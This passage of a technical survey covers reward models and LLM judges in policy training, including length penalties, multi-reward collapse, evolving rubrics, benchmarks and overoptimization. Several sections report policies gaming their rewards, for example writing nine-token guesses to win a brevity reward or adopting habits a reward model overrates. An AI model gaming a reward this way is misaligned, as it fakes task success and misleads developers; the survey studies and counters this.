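Another option is to learn less from scores that the judge is unsure about. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, tried this with a system called COSE, in which one language model writes reasoning questions, checks them, answers them and judges the answers. The model's confidence in a judgement of $T$ tokens is

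$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{H_t}{\log |V|}\right)$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The update for an answer is multiplied by

$$w = \mathrm{clip}(v\,c_V\,c_J,\ 0.1,\ 1)$$

where $v$ is the model's rating of the question, $c_V$ its confidence in that rating and $c_J$ its confidence in its judgement of the answer. The floor of 0.1 keeps doubtful answers in the training. In one of the paper's examples, the factors are 0.78, 0.91 and 0.94, and the weight is 0.67. In another, the judge half accepts a wrong answer. The factors there are 0.51, 0.62 and 0.31, so the weight is 0.1.

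Such weights help if the judge is right more often when it is confident. Suppose half of its verdicts are confident, and 90% of those are right, compared with 60% of the rest. With equal weights, 25% of the training signal pushes the policy in the wrong direction. With weights of 1 and 0.2, the share falls to 15%. If both kinds of verdict were right 75% of the time, the share would stay at 25% and the weights would only waste data.

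COSE's formula seems poorly suited to detecting uncertainty about a verdict. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a judge that gives "right" and "wrong" a 50% probability each still has a confidence of 0.94 at that token, and averaging over the whole judgement makes even this small drop hard to detect. A confidence of 0.31, as in the paper's example, would require the judge to be as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking each token at random from several thousand. Much of the variation in the weights may instead come from $v$, the rating of the question.

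Removing the weights lowered the average maths score from 81.4 to 68.9 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 79.6 to 69.3 for Qwen3-0.6B. This test doesn't separate the effect of confidence from that of the question rating. Four other measures of confidence gave averages within one point of the original measure's. Wei and colleagues conclude that the exact measure matters little, but the averages would also be similar if confidence itself mattered little.

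Some of the gains are also hard to believe. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's score rose from 30% to 83% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the small model GPT-4.1-nano graded the answers. On programming tasks, where tests checked the answers, its average rose only from 44.1% to 48.3%.

COSE used reasoning questions, and confidence would be harder to measure on preference tasks. After writing a rationale, a judge nearly always gives its verdict a probability close to 1, so weighting by token probabilities would treat almost every judgement the same. Agreement between several sampled judgements captures more of the uncertainty. Neither measure detects a consistent bias. A judge that favours long stories may do so with high confidence and in every sample, in which case reducing the weight of uncertain verdicts increases the bias's influence on training. Before training,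 developers can check on labelled pairs whether the judge's accuracy rises with its confidence.

### Correcting for length

When Nvidia trained a policy with its generative judge, as Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes, the responses quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer, although the judge read only the answer. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so if answers that follow long reasoning win slightly more often, training favours long reasoning. Nvidia doesn't consider this reward hacking and compares it to *DeepSeek-R1*, where the model also reasoned for longer to earn better rewards. But chat requests seldom need so much reasoning, so the team added a correction:

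$$R_i = R_i^{\text{judge}} + 0.5\,\big(w_i^{\text{think}} - \bar{w}^{\text{think}}\big) + 0.5\,\big(w_i^{\text{answer}} - \bar{w}^{\text{answer}}\big)$$

The weight $w$ is 1 for the shortest text in the group, 0 for the longest, and scales linearly with length in between. $\bar{w}$ is the group's average weight. If four stories follow 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens of reasoning, their rewards change by +0.25, +0.08, −0.08 and −0.25. These changes add up to zero, so the group's average reward stays the same. GRPO subtracts that average, so only the differences between rewards affect the policy. A response that is the shortest in both parts gains one point relative to a response that is the longest in both, which is a large amount when the judge scores from 1 to 5.

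The correction doesn't depend on how much the lengths differ. Reasoning of 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens would produce the same four changes, much as GRPO's division by the standard deviation treats small and large score gaps alike.

A second rule rewards brevity only in high-scoring responses. The response with the shortest reasoning gets an extra 0.5, and so does the one with the shortest answer, but only if the judge's score for that response reaches the group's 80th percentile. If the shortest one scores lower, no response gets that bonus. Nvidia reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy, but doesn't separate the effects of the two rules.

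Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue against adding a length term at all, because a policy can then earn reward by being brief however bad its answers are. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies instead:

$$\hat{R}_i = \frac{R_i}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the response's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ is 0.33. A story with a reward of 0.8 ends up with 0.69 at half the average length and 0.48 at twice the average. A story with a reward of 0.1 ends up with 0.09 and 0.06, so being short gains it very little. Multiplying works only with positive rewards, because a negative reward would become less negative as the answer got longer. The team therefore converts the reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1.

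The team requires that an answer with the group's top reward and average length not get a negative advantage. To choose $\alpha$, they try several values at the start of training and take the largest one that meets this requirement in nearly every group.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation weakens the argument for multiplying. If every story in a group has the same reward, whether 0.1 or 0.8, only length separates them, and the division turns their tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Multiplying therefore keeps bad stories from gaining much by being short only when the group also contains better ones.

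The method still worked well in chat training with a scalar reward model. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Policy | Arena-Hard score | Tokens per answer | AlpacaEval score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with rescaled rewards | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9, while rescaling raised it to 44.1.

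In the same paper's experiments, every added length penalty reduced performance on the task. Training collapsed with the penalty from the model Kimi k1.5, which closely resembles Nvidia's correction. Nvidia reports no such problem, possibly because its correction was small compared with the range of the judge's scores, while the Kimi penalty has the same range as a 0-or-1 reward for correctness.

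### When the easier reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking*, published in October 2026, analyses how the ratio between two such rewards decides which one the policy ends up serving. In a simplified version of its model, the policy can make a serious attempt, which earns the correctness reward with probability $\rho$, or write a short guess, which is always wrong but always earns the brevity reward. With weights $w_C$ for correctness and $w_B$ for brevity, the average rewards are $\rho w_C$ and $w_B$. Serious attempts pay better only if

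$$\rho > \frac{w_B}{w_C}$$

With equal weights, serious attempts can at best match the average reward for guessing, and only if they all succeed. Li, Woo and colleagues prove for their model that GRPO then moves the policy towards the easier reward from any starting point, even if the policy begins by making mostly serious attempts. With weights of 0.9 on the harder reward and 0.1 on the easier one, serious attempts get a higher average reward than guessing on prompts where more than 11% of them succeed.

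Even a small weight can be unsafe on hard prompts, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose none of eight answers is correct and two are short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0, so their advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. A weight of 1 would give the same advantages, so the small weight doesn't reduce how strongly the policy learns to be brief from prompts it can't solve.

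The team trained Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems, with a brevity reward for responses under 200 tokens. The table shows the percentage of new problems the policy solved within four attempts, which was 7.6% before training.

| Reward | Problems solved (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4 | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0 | 9 |
| The same, without GRPO's division | 21.2 | 9 |
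| The same, with each reward standardised separately | 21.7 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3 | 9 |
| Brevity counted only in correct answers | 58.1 | 175 |

In four of the six runs, the policy stopped reasoning and wrote only guesses. Leaving out the division didn't prevent this, because guessing still gets a higher reward on average when the weights are equal. The team also tested a smaller model with a different easy reward, giving that reward weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it in any run.

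The last row of the table uses a gate, so length affects the reward only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. To decide which reward should control the gate, the team first trains the policy briefly on each reward alone and chooses the one that changes the policy least, because they expect an easily exploited reward to cause larger changes. This method selected correctness in every setting, without using any information about which reward was the main one.

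Stories have no correct answer, so a gate for them needs another criterion. Rescaling acts as a soft gate because brevity adds more to a high reward than to a low one in the same group. Nvidia's 80th-percentile rule is a hard gate, but its threshold is relative to the group, so a few stories in a group of sixteen pass even if all of them are bad.

### Combining and replacing criteria

A rubric combines scores on several criteria into one reward. In *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), each criterion has a maximum score, and the reward is the sum of an answer's scores divided by the sum of the maximums. A criterion worth four points nominally counts twice as much as one worth two, but its actual influence also depends on how much its scores vary within the group. If all the stories get four out of four for plot, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO subtracts it.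 If the stories differ only on a two-point criterion, that criterion determines the whole update.

One remedy, called GDPO, standardises the scores on each criterion before adding them up. It addresses a problem described in *SAW* (2026), where different combinations of scores can produce the same advantage. Suppose story A meets one of two criteria and story B meets neither. The total rewards are 1 and 0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If A meets both criteria, the total rewards are 2 and 0, but the advantages don't change. Standardising the criteria separately gives A a total of +1 in the first case and +2 in the second. As *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects, GDPO still weights the criteria implicitly, and conflicting criteria can still interfere with each other.

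Tian and colleagues change the criteria themselves when they stop distinguishing between answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write video scripts, with GPT-5.4 writing the rubrics and Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge. Each update goes through these steps:

1. The policy writes eight scripts for a request, and the judge scores them on every criterion.
2. A program finds the criteria on which all eight scripts got full marks. Criteria on which all of them did badly stay, since the policy still has to learn to meet those.
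3. GPT-5.4 replaces up to three of the satisfied criteria with new ones, based on differences between the eight scripts that the remaining criteria miss.
4. The judge scores the same scripts on the new criteria, which keep the old maximum scores.
5. GRPO updates the policy with the new totals, and the revised rubric stays in use for that request.

In one case, all eight scripts included every element required for a ghost story. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script scored zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left its supernatural events unexplained.

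About 78% of these revisions restored some difference in scores between the scripts. Once a criterion was removed, the policy's scripts could fail to meet it again, but they still largely met the old requirements later in training. The method worked best when the new criteria described flaws to avoid. Those scripts averaged 75.8 out of 100, compared with 74.0 when the new criteria described qualities to aim for.

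GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also graded the final scripts, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences. Human raters also favored the new method's scripts over those from a policy trained on fixed rubrics. In 60 blind comparisons, a majority of three raters preferred the new method's script 38 times and the other script 13 times. The raters were computer science students, not screenwriters.

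*EvoRS*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), also changes how the criteria produce a reward. If a story contains invented statistics, a new criterion for accuracy may lower the story's total score only slightly, but a separate penalty can cancel most of its reward. The system stores its criteria, scoring methods and rules for combining scores as a small program. Every five training steps, a language model examines the policy's recent answers and their scores, looks for a weakness and proposes several revisions to the program. It then tests the revisions on the same answers. A revision replaces the current program only if it fixes the weakness and still distinguishes between answers to the same prompt.

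The next table compares both methods with an untrained policy and with a policy trained on a fixed rubric.

| Method and test | Untrained policy | Fixed rubric | Changing rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARE, video scripts (0–100) | 63.7 | 72.0 | 75.8 |
| RARE, WritingBench (1–10) | 8.22 | 8.26 | 8.34 |
| EvoRS, WritingBench (0–100) | 54.9 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| EvoRS, roleplay (0–100) | 60.9 | 60.0 | 65.7 |

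For RARE's video scripts, the fixed rubric is written separately for each request. A fixed rubric shared by all requests for the same type of video scored slightly higher, at 72.8.

Li, Chen and colleagues emphasise gains over the untrained policy of 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in roleplay. In writing, a fixed rubric also produced most of that gain, and EvoRS added only half a point more. In roleplay, the fixed rubrics made the policy slightly worse, so the whole gain depended on changing the rewards.

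A policy trained from the start with EvoRS's final reward program scored 56.3 in writing and 60.6 in roleplay, about the same as with a fixed rubric. A reward program fitted to a late policy's weaknesses apparently doesn't suit an early one. Changing only the criteria gave 56.6 and 61.2, so the scoring methods and combination rules mattered most in roleplay.

### Penalties for exploited patterns

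Where a reward model captures preferences that nobody can write down as a rubric, developers can keep it and correct only what the policy exploits. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a method called Dynalize, also published in October 2026. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

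where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the score from a scalar reward model, $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows undesirable behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 checks 32 recent answers and their scores for bad patterns that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty at a time, and only for a pattern it finds in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model checks every new answer against the current list of penalties. A penalty drops off the list when no answer in a batch triggers it.

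Baldo and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so a penalty subtracts the same half point however spread out the other scores in the group are. They still subtract the group mean, so if all the answers to a prompt share a habit, penalizing it lowers every reward equally and has no effect. The penalty therefore has to be introduced while some answers still lack the habit.

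They tested the method on clinical counselling and short stories. For each task, they trained one policy with the penalties and one without, for 200 steps each. The table gives each policy's best benchmark score during training and its average score towards the end.

| Task and reward | Best score | Score near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
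| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. The stories converged on a single theme whatever the prompt, and more than 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the habits that Dynalize had found. Repetitive patterns also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, but another model, Kimi K3, also rated the policy trained with penalties higher, at 4.05 against 3.59 near the end of training.

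Baldo and colleagues also used the list of habits to try to repair the counselling reward model. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs in which the rejected answer showed at least one habit, added them to the original 30,000 and retrained the model. The policy trained with it again improved at first and then got worse, mostly through new habits. The old and new reward models had been almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, at 78.5% and 78.6%.

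## Testing reliability on fixed preference data

The easiest way to check a judge is to run it on pairs of answers with known preference labels and measure its static accuracy, the share of pairs where its choice matches the label. The test uses a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones.

The meaning of an accuracy score depends on where the labels come from. A program can label answers to maths problems, but the label for a story may be one reader's vote, the majority view of several annotators or a stronger model's verdict. Errors can accumulate when one judge's verdicts serve as the labels for another. In the creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the reference judge agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of new story pairs, and a smaller judge agreed with the reference judge 83.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, the smaller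 judge would agree with the votes about 69% of the time (0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21).

Test designers can also damage a good answer, for instance by changing a fact. This makes the preference label certain, but the planted errors may differ from those a policy makes on its own.

### From RewardBench to harder tests

*RewardBench* (2024) was one of the first tests for reward models. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, so random guessing scores 50%. By 2025 the best models scored above 95%, which left little room to tell them apart. Some items also allow shortcuts. Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer3-Preference, point out that the preferred maths solutions put their result in a box, while the rejected ones write it after the heading "# Answer". GPT-4 supplied some of the chat labels, which favours models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

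*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the original RewardBench prompts with unpublished ones from real chatbot users. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the judge has to pick the one acceptable answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. These five cover factual errors, maths, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

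The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If a model gives "red" 8, "green" 6 and "brown" 5, the order is correct, but the spread of 2 between "red" and "green" exceeds the gap of 1 between "green" and "brown". A policy trained on those scores would be rewarded more for choosing "red" over "green" than for choosing "green" over "brown".

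*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models prefer style to substance. The rejected answer may differ from the preferred one by a single wrong word. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every preferred version with every rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt, as *AdaJudge* (2026) explains. The preferred answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the rejected answer does in the three hard ones, and the styles match in the other three. Guessing would score 50% at every level, while a judge that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones.

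JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. It has no tasks such as story writing, where both answers could be acceptable.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced PPE, the main test in the J1 experiments, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. It is designed to predict how good a policy a reward model will train. One part has 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 attempts at each prompt by the same model, so the wrong answers are real model errors. The team left out most prompts where nearly all the attempts were right or nearly all wrong. Random guessing scores 50% on pairs from either part.

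### Whether generative judges still lead

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026), Wang and colleagues rewarded generative judges for their reasons as well as their verdicts. The paper's best judge scored about 17 points higher than the best scalar model it was compared with on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but that scalar model dated from 2024. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) includes newer scalar models.

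| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 (%) | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Judge from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 30B | Generative | – | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | Generative | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Generative | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
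| Qwen3-32B with written rubrics | Generative | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |

Generative judges no longer lead overall. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters beats all the judges in the table on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and is two points behind the best on JudgeBench. The two Skywork models differ by ten points on RM-Bench, so the choice of base model can matter more than whether the reward model is generative.

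The results varied by domain. On RewardBench 2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, beat the best scalar model on maths (89.8% to 77.6%) but lost on factual accuracy (75.5% to 84.6%) and on staying on topic (80.5% to 98.4%). The judges trained on HelpSteer3-Preference similarly had a clear advantage on maths and code but none on chat.

Small differences between published scores are weak evidence that one model is better than another, because papers can report very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. *Skill-RM* gives RM-R1 56.1% on JudgeBench, while *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gives it 78.8%. For the Reward Reasoning Model on RM-Bench, the figures are 85.4% and 73.1%. One possible cause of the JudgeBench gap is that some evaluations count a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both presentation orders.

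### Reversing the order

Suppose a judge is right on 90% of pairs, whichever answer comes first. If its errors in the two orders were independent, it would be right in both orders on 81% of pairs. Real errors are correlated, because a passage that misleads the judge in one order will often mislead it in the other. If every error occurred in both orders, the judge would be right in both on 90% of pairs. If the order caused every error, so that the judge never got the same pair wrong in both orders, the figure would be 80%.

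When a verdict flips with the order, the judge is right exactly once. With $a$ for the average accuracy over both orders and $f$ for the share of pairs on which the verdict flips, the share of pairs that the judge gets right both times is therefore

$$c = a - \frac{f}{2}$$

Accuracy alone doesn't determine $c$, so researchers have to run every pair twice and count how often the verdict flips. The count matters most on difficult comparisons, where accuracy is lower. At an average accuracy of 60%, for example, $c$ can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

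In the storytelling experiments, Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the screenwriters in both orders on about a third of the training pairs, and 60% of the time on a separate test set. If the two sets are equally difficult, these figures imply that its verdict flipped on roughly half of all pairs when the order was reversed. A benchmark that shows each pair once, in random order, would measure the 60% agreement but not detect the flips.

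During policy training, Raychev and colleagues' program judges each pair in both orders and drops it if the verdicts cancel out. Verdicts that flip with the order therefore reduce the amount of training data instead of adding noise to it. Order seems to affect people less. On HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to 3, the annotators' average preference was −0.003, so they had no overall lean towards either position, though individual annotators may still have one.

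### When annotators disagree

A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Raw agreement is misleading, because two annotators who toss coins still agree on half of all pairs. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the labels were assigned to the items at random. Suppose two annotators each choose A half the time and disagree on 20% of a large set of pairs. Random assignment would give 50% disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The statistic works with any number of annotators, even if each labels only some of the items, and it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

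For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, a related statistic for pairs of annotators. It weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two ratings, so −3 against +3 counts nine times as much as −1 against +1. A value of 0.89 would normally indicate very strong agreement, but the team calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five people rated each pair of responses, and the team kept the three ratings closest to one another, then dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. If five annotators give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2, the first three ratings remain, and a 3–2 split becomes a unanimous preference. The filter therefore removes differences in taste as well as careless ratings.

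PPE's human votes have no such filter, and judges do much worse on them. An ensemble of language models had the highest accuracy, 68.6%. This may be close to the highest possible figure, since even a flawless judge can't match every vote when readers disagree. For example, if readers split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and 55 to 45 on the other half, the ceiling would be 72.5%. The real ceiling is unknown, because estimating it would take many votes on each pair. When Frick and colleagues used the ensemble's verdicts to rank 20 chatbots, the ranking nearly matched the users' (rank correlation 0.97), because much of the individual disagreement averages out over thousands of votes.

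Majority labels raise the highest accuracy a judge can reach, but they don't record how large the majority was. A story that 51% of readers prefer gets the same label as one that 99% prefer. Suppose 60% of readers like plain prose and 40% like ornate prose. A judge that always picks the plain story matches the majority's choice every time, and a policy trained with it will stop writing for the other 40%. Small panels also add noise. If three annotators are drawn from these readers, most of them will prefer the ornate story 35% of the time, and it will get the majority label.

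Two benchmarks address this problem. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests them on preferences that differ from person to person.

### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. To check this, a researcher groups the verdicts by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in an outcome and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A judge that is right 70% of the time and always gives its verdict 70% confidence scores 0.21. If it always gives 99% confidence, it scores 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving both answers 50%.

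*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that researchers who look only at benchmark accuracy may overlook calibration problems. PPE includes Brier scores, which measure predictions about which of two chatbots ranks higher overall. Some of these scores look excellent, such as 0.04 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the same model was right about only 66% of single votes, and a policy in training learns from single comparisons.

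Published calibration measurements are hard to find for judges that reason before giving a verdict. These judges are probably overconfident, because after the rationale is written, nearly all the probability goes to one verdict. GPT-4o's accuracy on PPE's human votes was about 67%, so if it gives nearly every verdict a probability close to 1, it is overconfident by about 30 percentage points.

### Length, style and long inputs

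Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to measure how much style distorts the choices of two scalar models, one trained on HelpSteer3's English data and one on its multilingual data. The English model preferred a correct concise answer to a flawed concise one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the flawed answer was longer, and to 54.9% when it also had Markdown formatting, which is not much better than guessing. For the multilingual model, the three figures were 84.7%, 78.3% and 76.7%.

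Writing a rationale doesn't remove the problem. The next table compares these two models with generative judges trained on the same data.

| Model and training data | Easy comparisons (%) | Hard comparisons (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, English | 92.1 | 71.1 | 21.0 |
| Generative, English | 90.5 | 72.1 | 18.4 |
| Scalar, multilingual | 86.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Generative, multilingual | 90.7 | 75.1 | 15.6 |

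The generative judge was slightly less sensitive to style than the scalar model when both were trained on English data, but much more sensitive when both were trained on multilingual data. The two types started from different base models, which may partly explain these differences. The training data had a large effect, at least for the scalar models.

Judges fail more completely on long inputs. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, tested judges on answers to questions about texts of up to 128,000 tokens. When the text was under 1,000 tokens, the best of four generative judges was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50% accuracy, and they didn't recover at greater lengths. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0% on reasoning tasks at 128,000 tokens.

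Random guessing would score 50%, so a score of 0% must have a cause other than poor judgement. Tang and colleagues found that judges often did not follow the required output format or gave verdicts that contradicted their own explanations. Some of the other errors may come from the labels, which are based on automatic measures such as how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A good answer that uses different words can therefore be labelled as the worse one.

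The full benchmark also includes tasks where the judge ranks up to four answers. Guessing would average 37.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 40.9%. Training on long examples raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 31.3% to 43.9%. The benchmark lengthens the source text, not the answers, so its results matter most for a judge checking a new chapter of the lighthouse story against all the earlier chapters.

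### Whether static scores predict training results

A developer usually wants to know which reward model will train the best policy, but accuracy on fixed preference data is only an indirect guide. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive relation between this accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Three other studies measured the relation in different ways.

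Frick and colleagues had nine reward models label the same answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. They then trained nine copies of that model with DPO, one on each set of labels, and put them on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. The reward models' accuracy on PPE's human votes had a correlation of 0.77 with the trained models' final ratings, while scores on the original RewardBench had a negative correlation. The PPE correlation rose to 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by its weakest categories instead of its average, perhaps because a model in training can exploit any weak spot in its reward model.

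Nine models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the observed value of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The policies' ratings were also close together, from 1172 to 1216, and four of the nine ended slightly below the untrained model's 1178.

Malik and colleagues compared two uses of a reward model. In the first, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. In the second, 17 reward models were used to train policies with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Very low scores predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. The exceptions were reward models built on a different base model from the policy's or trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of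 these produced much worse policies despite top scores. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring model's training recipe to their own base model.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, examined which kind of test predicts best. They used maths problems, where the true quality of an answer is known. For each of 14 reward models, they selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples, up to 1,024, and compared the reward model's curve with the curve for true quality. The degree of overoptimization is

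$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $f$ is the fitted curve for true quality, $g$ is the one for the reward model, and $x$ grows as the selection gets stricter, up to a maximum of $k$. If the area between the curves is 2 and the area under $f$ is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.2. A value near 0 means that the reward model stays reliable under pressure.

Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 judgements per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that could predict it with fewer judgements. They built 16 versions of a maths benchmark and calculated how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each version explained ($r^2$).

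| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, by an early GPT-4 (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 |
| One in three styles | One in three styles (as in RM-Bench) | 0.41 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 0.89 |
| The same, but all three must beat all the rejected ones | The same | 0.94 |

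RewardBench's maths items were a poor test partly because of answer length. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and GPT-4's were much longer, so a reward model could pass by preferring short answers. Using answers from several models improved the test more than restyling a single answer.

The version that best predicted $\gamma$ was not the best predictor of PPO results. One version had an $r^2$ of about 0.9 for $\gamma$ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a stable signal than on a perfect ranking, and they warn against designing benchmarks to match any single measure too closely.

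Predicting a reward model's downstream performance is even harder when people's preferences differ. *Personalized RewardBench* had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with PPO results and 0.26 with best-of-N selection, and the two older datasets in the comparison did worse. A reward model with a higher benchmark score can even produce a worse policy. HelpSteer3's multilingual scalar model beat the English one on RM-Bench, 82.4% to 79.9%, but the policy trained with it scored 69.8 on Arena Hard, against 87.0 for the English model's policy. The language model that graded Arena Hard may have given higher scores to the elaborate style that RM-Bench penalises.

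The policies in these studies learned from reward models that output scores without writing rationales, so the correlations may not hold for generative judges. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reason were more accurate on fixed story pairs than judges that answer immediately, but training with them usually produced worse policies.

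## Testing reliability by training policies

The most direct test of a judge is to train a policy with it and see how good the policy becomes. Lai and colleagues did this with two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model, which had similar accuracy on three preference benchmarks. They used each judge to train a copy of the same Qwen3-8B policy, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the average score of the policy trained with the Reward Reasoning Model collapsed.

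Evaluating a policy that writes stories requires judging its stories. A single training run can produce dozens of versions of the policy, and comparing them all reliably takes thousands of human judgements.

### The reference-judge design

To avoid that cost, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model. Their design has four steps:

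1. The large model, called the reference judge, labels pairs of answers.
2. Smaller judges learn from these labels.
3. Each smaller judge trains a policy.
4. The reference judge scores the policy's answers at intervals during training. These scores never enter the training.

If the small judge's scores keep rising while the reference judge's scores fall, the policy is exploiting errors that only the small judge makes. Gao and colleagues used scalar models for both, with 6 billion parameters in the reference judge and 3 million to 3 billion in the small judges. They saw this pattern in reinforcement learning and when they only picked the highest-scoring of $n$ answers.

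They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. These curves fitted the reference judge's scores:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

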